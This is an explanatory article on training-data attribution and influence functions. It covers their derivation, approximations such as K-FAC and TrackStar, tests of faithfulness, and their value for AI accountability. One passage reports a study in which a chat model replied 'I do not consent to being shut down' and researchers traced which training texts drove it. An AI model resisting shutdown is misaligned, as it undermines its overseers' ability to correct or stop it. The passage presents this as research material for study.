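# Can explanations based on training-data influence make AI systems transparent and accountable?

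## What influence-based explanations are and what is asked of them

An influence-based explanation of an AI model's output identifies the training examples that did most to make that output more or less likely. Most AI systems in use today learned their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so when a system produces something surprising or harmful, it makes sense to ask which examples contributed to it. Methods for answering that question are called training data attribution. Developers use them to find faults in models and datasets. Some researchers hope that people outside the AI companies could also use them to understand what a model did and to hold somebody to account for it.

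### Training and the black box

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a question to a chatbot, and computes an output. Training sets the parameters. A program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and computes the loss, a number that is large when the output is badly wrong and close to zero when it is nearly right. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the dataset until the average loss is low enough. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the correct answer at each point is the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train a chat model further on examples or ratings of good replies, which is called fine-tuning.

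A trained model doesn't record which examples changed which parameters. Each example changed a huge number of parameters slightly, and later changes mixed with earlier ones. An engineer can print out every parameter and still have no idea why the model scored one applicant below the cutoff, which is what people mean when they call such a model a black box. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that, in the worst case, measuring a single example's effect may require repeating the whole of training. They grant that using only models simple enough to read may suit some settings, but they argue that bad data can ruin a simple model too and that a large loss of accuracy is hard to justify.

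Models can also be opaque because companies keep information about them secret. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) observes that commercial language-model services do not disclose what they trained on. A company's own engineers face only the model's complexity, while everyone else also faces the secrecy, which a clever formula cannot remove.

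### A refused loan and a reply about shutdown

Suppose a bank has trained a model on 50,000 of its past loans. Each record includes the borrower's income, debts and type of work, and whether the borrower repaid. A self-employed translator applies for a loan, and the bank turns her down because the model gives her a credit score just below the bank's cutoff. An influence-based explanation of the refusal would be a list of past loans. Four loans to self-employed borrowers with short trading histories who defaulted might appear near the top, all of which lowered her score. A few loans to people with her income who repaid might appear further down, which raised it.

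Each loan has an influence score, an estimate of how much the output would change if that record had counted slightly more or less in training. The output to be explained, here the refusal, is called the query. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its output, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. If one of the four defaulters had in fact repaid and a clerk had entered the wrong code, nobody would find the error by inspecting the model's parameters.

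Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ran a real experiment much like this. They trained a simple statistical model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children it had not seen before. The problem was not apparent from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence scores were a very strong clue, because for a child the model had got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The result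 is clear, but the test was easy, since the researchers had planted the fault themselves and used the simple kind of model that the theory fits best.

In the other case, a user tells a chat model that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to a shutdown, and the reply includes the sentence "I do not consent to being shut down." Grosse, Bae and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, searched for the training texts that did most to make this reply likely (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. A piece about chronic illness, told in the voices of the sufferer's body and mind, also ranked high. These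 texts share few words with the reply, but like it, they express a wish to go on living or running.

The same search on a model with 810 million parameters found little beyond bits of shared wording. One text was a news item on a government that had "no right to continue existing", and another was a history of Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. For both lists, a fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, but the team computed the scores on models that had not been fine-tuned. They could also search only a fraction of the training text.

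Other kinds of explanation would treat these cases differently. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, so the translator might learn that her type of work counted against her. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the model for the components that produced the reply about shutdown. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these approaches share most of their techniques with data attribution and differ mainly in what they score. Dataset documentation describes where a whole collection came from but doesn't link individual items to particular outputs. Of the four, only influence-based explanation traces a single output to particular training examples, and so potentially to the people who wrote or collected them. Like feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability, it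 is usually applied post hoc to a finished model that wasn't built to be explained, which brings philosophical limits of its own.

### From outliers to neural networks

The idea of influence began with statisticians' worry about outliers. When a straight line is fitted by least squares, a single outlier can move it arbitrarily far. In a textbook illustration that Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce, one bad point turns the line almost perpendicular to the trend in the others. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimate, or how fast the estimate starts to change as the data change. Jaeckel had published a closely related method two years earlier, and Cook and Weisberg later used such ideas to build diagnostics for regression. Their datasets were tiny by present standards (one had 24 observations), and the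 purpose was to protect an estimate from its data, not to explain a decision to the person it affected.

Koh and Liang adapted the classical influence formula to larger models and used it to explain predictions. The formula needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model, and it assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. They found approximations that need less computation, and reported that the estimates were still informative on small networks that violated the assumption. They opened with the question "Why did the system make this prediction?" and said that answering it could give end-users explanations of actions that affect them, among other benefits. They hoped the approach would become "a standard part of the toolkit" for building and diagnosing models.

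Their experiments, though, all addressed developers' concerns. They compared two image classifiers, traced the hospital fault, found mislabelled spam, and showed that slightly doctored training images could flip a prediction. None of the experiments showed influence scores to patients. Much of the later dispute is over whether the method can also serve the people affected by a model's decisions.

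The field has since grown to include more than one formula. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts its methods by three choices: which model behaviour to explain, which unit of training data to credit (a word fragment, a document, a group of documents or a whole domain) and which measure of influence to use. Influence functions, the approach developed from Hampel through Koh and Liang, are one such measure.

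### What transparency and accountability ask for

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes transparency as supporting "appropriate human understanding", which different people seek for different ends. This requires more than releasing information, which is all people often mean by the word. On this view, a list of training examples is transparent only to a particular person for a particular purpose. An engineer may learn a great deal from four loan records that mean nothing to the translator. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) rejects the assumption that seeing a thing leads to understanding it.

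*Transparency* (2017) distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. It lists making users comfortable enough to keep using a system as one possible aim of an explanation. For example, a bank could explain its refusal to the translator for its own benefit, by picking the loan records most likely to make her accept it.

Accountability requires more than transparency. Most writers on AI borrow their definition of it from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. Under this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad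 publicity, and they need only be possible. Bovens uses the neutral word "consequences" because a forum may also reward the actor. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, because information can be published without any particular body scrutinising it.

For AI, the actor is a person or an organisation. *No One to Blame* (2026) says developers and users must explain and justify a system's design and decisions, with regulators as one possible forum. So the bank, not its model, answers for the refused loan. An influence list can still serve as evidence, since *Accountability Capture* (2025) counts any record as potential support for accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. But the list helps far more with explaining a decision than with justifying it. "These four defaults lowered your score" doesn't explain why the bank thought it fair to judge a translator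 by them. A forum may also ask and get no answer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which looks at challenges from people affected by AI systems, says the organisations they confront may comply, bargain, deflect or refuse.

### Five audiences, five requirements

The developer wants to repair the model by finding the miscoded loan, correcting it and training again. The affected person, here the translator, wants to know whether the refusal was right and what she can do about it. An auditor, perhaps from a regulator, wants to test the bank's explanation independently.

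A rights-holder, such as the writer of the Hal scene, might instead want cred, payment, or the removal of the book from the training data. Wührl and colleagues show how widely these wishes vary even within one trade. Some creators depend on their reputation and need their names attached to their work, while others mainly want the money and could be satisfied with a blanket licence. Finally, an alignment researcher, who works on making an AI system's aims and conduct agree with human values, wants to know what sort of behaviour the shutdown reply is. Grosse and colleagues ask whether a model that begs for its survival is combining passages from its training text or drawing on something more like a developed picture of the world, because the answer affects how to align it.

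An explanation that served all five would have to meet these requirements:

1. It predicts real effects. If the developer deletes the four defaulted loans and retrains the model, the translator's credit score should rise by about as much as the influence scores implied. The change that follows from deleting one example and retraining is the leave-one-out effect, and influence scores are faithful to the extent that they predict what retraining on changed data would do.
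2. It names relevant examples, meaning ones with the property that the query depends on. The page on Anglican bishops may really have nudged the smaller model towards its reply, yet it tells an alignment researcher next to nothing about shutdown.
3. Its audience can understand it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes transparency materials as largely the work of technical people for technical people, and makes their value for accountability depend on an audience able to engage critically with them.
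4. Outsiders can check it. Without access to the training data the task of scoring individual examples largely breaks down, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes. An auditor who holds only the bank's printout is back to taking the bank's word.
5. It connects to someone's responsibility. The list ends in data, and accountability needs the person who chose the data, coded it or decided to rely on it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a new scoring method, carries the warning that scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to payment.

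The first two are enough for a developer, but the translator needs all five. Whether people think such explanations can make AI transparent and accountable depends largely on how many of the five they think the method can meet.

Supporters say that influence-based explanations can make AI systems transparent and accountable, given better methods and access to the data. *Data Attribution* (Ma, 2025) presents the approach as a route to trustworthy AI, and Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, expect AI labs to become more accountable if they ever open such tools to the public. Sceptics say that the scores are too unreliable, or too easy for a model's owner to change, to be used this way. They can cite *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026), which shows that ordinary further training can cut the pay that mainstream attribution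 methods would award to authors. Others would keep the method as a tool for developers. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) gives this position some support, since its interviews with ten practitioners suggested that the people who build models need the method, rather than those who use them.

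## How an influence score is calculated

To measure the leave-one-out effect of every past loan on the translator's credit score, the bank would need 50,000 more training runs. That would be barely feasible with a simple model, but training a large language model even once can cost millions of dollars. An influence function uses calculus to estimate the results of all those runs from a single trained model.

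### Giving one example slightly more weight

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over n examples. Write θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and θ̂ for the values that training arrives at. Koh and Liang begin by giving one example a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When ε is zero, this is ordinary training. The extra term cancels z's share of the average when ε is −1/n, which is the same as deleting z. The task is then to work out how the best parameters change as ε goes from zero to −1/n.

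The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. At a minimum the gradients of all the terms add up to zero, because otherwise some small change in the parameters would lower the total further:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

A change in ε upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move until it returns. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. Where the loss curves steeply, a tiny move restores the balance. Where it is nearly flat, the parameters must move a long way. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set out the derivation in full. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

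H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, is the many-parameter version of dividing by the curvature.

The last step goes from the parameters to the query, q. The gradient of the query's loss tells how that loss responds to a small move in each parameter, so multiplying it by the move gives the change in the loss. With ε set to −1/n, the estimated change from deleting z is

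(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T marks a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so most researchers drop it and use the rest as the influence score.

With this sign, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the query's loss, so the example supported the output. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to the example, which reverses the sign and so the meaning of a positive score. Anyone comparing lists from two programs has to check which convention each uses. Any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters can also replace the query's loss. For the translator, the natural choice is her credit score, since nobody knows whether she would have repaid.

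Koh and Liang point out that, besides resembling the query, an example is more influential if it has a high loss, which is why outliers can dominate a model. It is also more influential if its gradient points in a direction where the model can change without much increasing the loss on the rest of the data. This helps to explain why the four remaining children in the hospital experiment had so much influence, since few other records constrained what the model learned about being a child.

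### Three points and a line

Suppose the model is y = θx, with one parameter, the training data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the loss is half the squared error. The least-squares fit is θ̂ = 23/14, or about 1.643. Without the third point, θ̂ would be exactly 1, because the other two points lie on the line y = x.

This effect can be estimated without retraining, using the third point's gradient and the total curvature. The fitted line passes through 4.93 at x = 3, which is 1.07 below the point, so the gradient is −3 × 1.07 = −3.21. Each point adds x² to the curvature, which gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. (Using totals instead of averages makes the factors of n cancel.) Deleting the point should therefore change θ by −3.21/14, or −0.23, to about 1.413. At x = 2, the model's prediction actually falls from 3.29 to 2.00, while the estimated prediction is 2.83. The estimated change is in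 the right direction but is only 36% of the true change.

The error comes from dividing by 14. The third point contributes 9 of that 14, so removing the point leaves 5. Dividing by 5 gives −0.643, the true change. Statisticians call the ratio 9/14 the point's leverage. The influence function leaves leverage out because it describes an infinitesimal change in the point's weight, which hardly alters the curvature.

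The other two points show the same pattern. The query in this table is a new case at x = 2 with a true value of 2, and the original model's loss on it is 0.83.

| Point removed | Leverage | θ, estimated | θ, retrained | Change in query loss, estimated | Change in query loss, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 1.689 | 1.692 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 1.827 | 1.900 | +0.47 | +0.79 |
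| (3, 6) | 0.64 | 1.413 | 1.000 | −0.59 | −0.83 |

All three estimates have the right sign and are ranked correctly by size, but the errors in θ grow with the leverage. A developer who only wants to know which record to inspect first could use these scores as they are. But if the bank told the translator that her credit score would have been 12 points higher without the four defaults, the sizes would need to be right too.

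*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the problem by dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage. Here this turns 1.413 into exactly 1.0, because a squared-error loss has the same curvature everywhere. The correction is only approximate for logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, but it takes almost no computation. If someone deletes many points at once, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) recommends dividing again by the fraction of the data that remains.

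How much this correction matters depends on the size of the model relative to its data. In an ordinary regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. If the bank's model had 20 parameters and 50,000 loans, the average leverage would be 0.0004 and the correction would be negligible for most records. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that uncorrected scores tend to be too small when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more. But Deng and colleagues report that leverage was left out of TRAK, a popular variant of the influence function, after its designers found that it had little effect on their results.

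### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian there is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Koh and Liang get both by assuming a strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, loss. The regression above has such a loss, but neural networks generally don't. Many different settings of a network's parameters can give equally good results, so the loss is flat in some directions and the formula in effect divides by zero. Developers also tend to stop training before reaching a minimum, to save money or to keep the model from fitting noise. The gradients then don't cancel, and the curvature in some directions can be negative.

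Researchers have two standard fixes for zero or negative curvature. One replaces the Hessian, H, with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters and never has negative curvature. The other, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which rules out dividing by zero. Grosse and colleagues use both, so their scores contain (G + λI)⁻¹ where the original formula has H⁻¹.

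The repaired formula no longer estimates quite the leave-one-out effect, which involves training a new model. Following earlier work by Bae and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues interpret it as the effect of giving an example more weight while penalising the network for moving away from its current parameters and outputs. This is a small adjustment to a finished model, so experiments are needed to test how well the scores still predict retraining. The damping constant is also hard to choose. Deng and colleagues note that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate, and that without retraining there is no clear standard for setting it.

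### Approximating the Hessian in a large model

A network with 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10 million billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian. They approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(q) step by step, once for each query, and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example. According to Grosse and colleagues, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Most later methods replace the Hessian with something simpler.

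Leaving out curvature altogether takes the least computation. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by tracking how training on an example z changes the query's loss. Each training step on z moves the parameters against z's gradient, which changes the query's loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of z's gradient and the query's. TracIn adds up these changes over the steps that used z, in practice using a handful of saved copies of the model. Gradient similarity simplifies this further by using only the final model. It needs one gradient for each example, and Sindlinger and colleagues say it takes by far the least computation of the gradient methods they tested.

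Leaving out the Hessian discards information about how other examples resist a change in the parameters. This doesn't affect the ranking in the three-point regression, because there is only one parameter and every score is divided by the same 14. With more parameters, it can affect the ranking a great deal. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at one picture of a 7. Without the Hessian, every other 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful. But many of the 7s were harmful, because they looked so different from this one that they made the model less likely to call it a 7.

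K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps much more. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and treats the network's layers as independent, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, an example's gradient is the product of two lists, the signals that enter the layer and the error signals that come back to it from the output. K-FAC assumes that these are statistically unrelated, so it can store one table for the incoming signals and one for the errors. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and K-FAC stores two tables of a million numbers each for it instead of one table of a trillion. Filling the tables requires a pass over the training data, and the method ignores any interaction between layers.

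The eigenvalue-corrected form, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues used it for their models of up to 52 billion parameters, though they counted only the parameters in one type of layer and held the rest fixed. The correction may not be worth the extra computation. In a small check with 16 pairs of queries, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked the examples almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order.

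How they applied the method mattered far more. When they compressed the queries' gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, the results had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from versions that compressed the training gradients. So a bank and its auditor could both truthfully report using K-FAC and still produce different lists of loans. Sixteen pairs are too few to establish how often that would happen.

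### Storing the gradients

Even if the Hessian takes little compute, an influence score also requires the gradients of the training examples. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these for an entire pretraining corpus would take as much compute as the pretraining, and in the simplest arrangement they would have to repeat it for every query. They tried two ways to reduce this work. The first kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which is quick but misses texts that share an idea with the query but few words. The second compressed the queries' gradients so that hundreds of them fit in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them at once.

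TrackStar goes further and stores the training gradients for reuse. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built it at Google DeepMind and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million texts, without filtering any out beforehand. It processes each gradient as follows:

1. It divides each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, so that a few unusually active parts of the network don't swamp the rest.
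2. It compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which mixes them with random weights in a way that roughly preserves dot products.
3. It applies an approximate inverse Hessian to the compressed gradients, built from how they vary together across examples.
4. It scales the result to a length of one.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. In the third step, Chang and colleagues include gradients from the queries as well as from the training texts, to give less weight to whatever the queries have in common. Without the query gradients, the top results tended to be texts that merely matched the template of the question, such as "is located in the following country".

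TrackStar approximates curvature in the compressed space, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the size of the model and the dataset. The projection discards detail, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that TrackStar's substitute for the Hessian is only loosely related to the real one. Storing the compressed gradients for 365 million texts takes about 24 trillion numbers, but each new query then requires only computing its own gradient and searching the stored ones.

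### What normalising the scores changes

TrackStar's last step scales each gradient to the same length, which changes what the score measures. Without this step, the score is a dot product, which can be large because two gradients point the same way or because one of them is very long. Garbled or unusual texts often have long gradients, so they can rank near the top for every query. After scaling, the score is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on their directions.

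The normalised score no longer estimates the effect of deletion. The three-point regression has only two directions, up and down, so normalising would give scores of +1, +1 and −1 and erase the difference between a point that barely moves the line and one that moves it a long way. According to Chang and colleagues, the normalised score picks out the examples that change the query's loss the most for a given overall effect on the model. That suits a search for loans that bear specifically on the translator's case. But it may lower the rank of a badly miscoded record that distorted everybody's credit score, including hers. She also cannot tell from a loan's score of 0.3 how many points she would gain if the bank deleted that loan.

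### Following the run, or repeating it

Influence functions use only the final trained model, which is why they rely on assumptions about a minimum. Unrolling methods follow the training run. A run is a long chain of small updates, each starting from the parameters the previous one left, so changing an example's weight can affect every later update and the final output. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through the chain to compute the derivative of the output with respect to that weight almost exactly. SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) reduces the computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

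Unrolling doesn't require the training run to have reached a minimum, and it can account for an example having more effect because it came late in the run. But it needs a record of the run, or at least several saved copies of the model, which someone who receives only the finished model won't have. Sindlinger and colleagues thought both methods might match the leave-one-out effect more closely, but left them out of their experiments because they scale poorly to many queries.

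Another approach retrains the model, which takes more computation. Ilyas and colleagues proposed one such method, datamodels, in 2022. It involves training many models on random subsets of the data and recording each model's output for the query. An ordinary regression then predicts the output based on which examples the subset included, and each example's coefficient is its score. Empirical influence, a simpler score, is the average output of the models trained with the example minus the average output of those trained without it. Shapley values, which divide credit among the examples, also average over subsets.

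Neither approach needs gradients or a Hessian, and averaging over many runs reduces the effect of randomness in any single run. Chang and colleagues say that such methods give some of the best results but are impractical for language-model pretraining because even one run is expensive.

They also measure something slightly different from the leave-one-out effect. The three points above form three subsets of two, which give predictions at x = 2 of 2.00, 3.80 and 3.38. The two subsets containing the third point give an average of 3.59, and the one without it gives 2.00, so the point's empirical influence on the prediction is 1.59. Deleting it from the full set lowers the prediction by 1.29, and the influence function estimates 0.46. The influence function is meant to approximate deletion, so the gap between 0.46 and 1.29 is an error. The 1.59 is as correct as the 1.29, but it measures what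 the point contributes to a smaller dataset.

### From the output back to the training text

Because the Hessian is symmetric, swapping the training example and the query leaves the influence score unchanged. One can therefore estimate how a training text affected an output by training the model a little on the output and measuring how its loss on the training text changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this idea, which Ko and colleagues had earlier called the mirrored influence hypothesis.

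The researchers take a text that the model has generated and make two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the text more likely, and the other for ten steps in the opposite direction to make it less likely. Each step changes the parameters least where the loss on the training data is most sensitive to them, so that the copies keep the rest of what they learned. The researchers then measure the loss on every training passage under both copies. The passages whose loss differs most between the copies, in either direction, count as the most influential.

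This avoids computing a gradient for each training passage when a query arrives, and it can score a sentence as easily as a whole book. However, each new query requires two fresh copies of the model and two passes over the training text. Using only the size of the difference also discards its sign, so the list mixes passages that supported the output with passages that worked against it. A bank couldn't use the list to separate the loans that lowered the translator's credit score from those that raised it.

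Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts and on literary texts. When they removed the method's top-ranked passages and retrained, the loss on the output rose more than when they removed the passages chosen by TrackStar or by two ordinary search methods. They had the resources to do this for only four generated texts, and they ran TrackStar without its adjustment for the queries' shared features.

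### Word overlap and embeddings

The search methods in that comparison use no information about how the model learned. BM25, a standard formula in search engines since the 1990s, scores a text by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight than common ones. An embedding model such as Gecko turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both methods take little computation, and both would return the same results for any two models that gave the same reply, even if one of them had never trained on the texts returned. Researchers use them mainly as a baseline, since there is little reason to compute gradients if a search engine does as well.

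Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, try to combine the speed of an embedding with some of the information in the gradients. They compute gradient similarities for a sample of texts and train a small embedding model to reproduce the resulting rankings. In one test, they searched a pool of 10,000 examples for 66 toxic ones. A gradient method called LESS took about 4,800 seconds, while Influcoder took 126 seconds plus 247 for setup. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, LESS scored 0.66, Influcoder 0.65, the same type of embedding without this training 0.54, and BM25 0.29.

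Influcoder's performance drops sharply on kinds of text that it didn't see in training. It also imitates gradient similarity, which doesn't use the Hessian, so even a perfect copy would make the same errors as that method.

The inputs in the table below matter to an auditor as much as the computing requirements do. An auditor with the training data but not the model's parameters could run BM25 or a general embedding search, but none of the gradient methods.

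| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Training data and the training program | One full training run per example | What would the output be if this example had been missing? |
| Influence function with the full Hessian | Final parameters and training data | Building and inverting the Hessian, feasible only for small models | Roughly how would the output change if this example counted slightly less? |
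| TracIn and gradient similarity | Training data, with saved copies of the model or only the last | One gradient per example and copy | Did training on this example push the query's loss down? |
| TrackStar | Final parameters, optimiser records and training data | One gradient per example, plus a very large store | Which examples push most specifically towards this output? |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Final parameters and training data | One or two passes to fit the curvature, then a gradient per example | How would a small adjustment to the finished model, giving this example more weight, change the output? |
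| SOURCE and MAGIC | Saved copies or a full record of the training run | Much more work per query than gradient similarity | How would the output change if this run had given the example less weight? |
| Datamodels and empirical influence | Training data and the training program | Many full training runs | What does this example add on average across random subsets? |
| Bidirectional gradient optimisation | Final parameters and training data | Twenty training steps and two readings of the data per query | Which training texts does the model fit differently after training on its own output? |
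| BM25 and general embeddings | Training data and the output | An ordinary text search | Which texts share words or meaning with the output? |
| Influcoder | Training data, plus the model's gradients for a sample | A short set-up, then a text search | Which examples would gradient similarity probably rank highest? |

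## Whether the scores predict the effect of retraining

To test whether influence scores are faithful, researchers delete training examples, retrain the model, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. They use models small enough to retrain hundreds or thousands of times. In early tests on neural networks, the predicted and actual changes matched poorly, and researchers argued for several years over whether the scores or the tests were at fault.

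### Two measures of faithfulness

The older measure is the leave-one-out correlation. A researcher picks a query and a few dozen training examples, retrains the model once for each example with that example left out, and compares the actual changes in the query's loss with the predicted ones. The comparison is usually a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. It is 1 if the two rankings agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

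Most recent studies use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the procedure. The researcher removes a random subset S of a fixed size, such as 1% of the training data, retrains the model, records the query's loss, and repeats this for many subsets. The predicted change for each subset is the sum of the removed examples' influence scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, across all the subsets, between

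Σ s(i) for i in S, and L(q, θ̂₋S) − L(q, θ̂)

Here s(i) is the score of example i, and θ̂₋S stands for the parameters after retraining without S. Researchers usually average the result over many queries.

A method can do well on a leave-one-out test and badly on the LDS. If it is right about the 40 most influential of the bank's past loans and wrong about the other 49,960, a leave-one-out test on those 40 would give a high correlation. The LDS would be low, because a random 1% of the data is 500 loans, nearly all from the badly scored majority. A method can also do better on the LDS than on a leave-one-out test, because deleting one loan may change the output so little that random variation between training runs hides the effect, while deleting 500 changes it enough to measure.

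A high LDS is therefore weak evidence about the few loans that the bank would show the translator. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained on 300 subsets, each with 1% of the data removed, so any given example was missing from only about three of them. Neither measure tests whether the predicted effects are the right size, so a method that understated every effect tenfold could still get a perfect Spearman correlation.

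### The fragility dispute

Koh and Liang's original evidence for neural networks came from a network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far that success extended. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough that they could compute its full Hessian. They trained the network for 60,000 steps, then removed one flower at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the finished parameters. The Spearman correlation between the influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

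The results were mixed on larger image classifiers. When the query was the worst-predicted handwritten digit, the correlation was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the worst-predicted image and 0.09 for a typical one. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-18, a shallower network, was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both queries tested.

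The ImageNet experiment also exposed a weakness in the test. To measure the effect of deleting a photograph, Basu and colleagues trained the finished model for two more passes over the remaining data. But two more passes over the complete data lowered the loss on one query by 0.68, and any effect of a single photograph would be hard to see next to a change that large. Basu and colleagues acknowledged that their ground truth was noisy and suggested removing groups of examples instead.

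In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times in each setting and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. Basu and colleagues had reported no significance tests. However, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer and computed the scores for that layer alone. This makes the loss closer to the bowl shape that the theory assumes, which could hide an effect of depth.

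Epifano and colleagues also got poor results on bigger networks, with a significant correlation only for the smallest, which was trained on digits. Even that correlation was misleading. The digit network and one trained on Iris both had an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.85, but the estimates matched the true changes on Iris and deviated widely from them on the digits. The digit network's loss also jumped during retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum where the formula applies. Epifano and colleagues concluded that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility. Both teams therefore found that scores for larger networks did badly on this test, but they disagreed about the cause.

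### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed an answer that Grosse and colleagues later adopted for their large language models. They divided the gap between an influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Retraining from scratch begins with random parameters, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones. A neural network has many minima, so the two can end up in different places.
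2. The proximity gap. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
3. The non-convergence gap. If the developer stopped training early, retraining also continues the unfinished training, which changes the model whether or not anyone deletes an example.
4. Linearisation error. The formula treats the model's response to a deletion as a straight line.
5. Solver error. The program only approximates the multiplication by the inverse Hessian.

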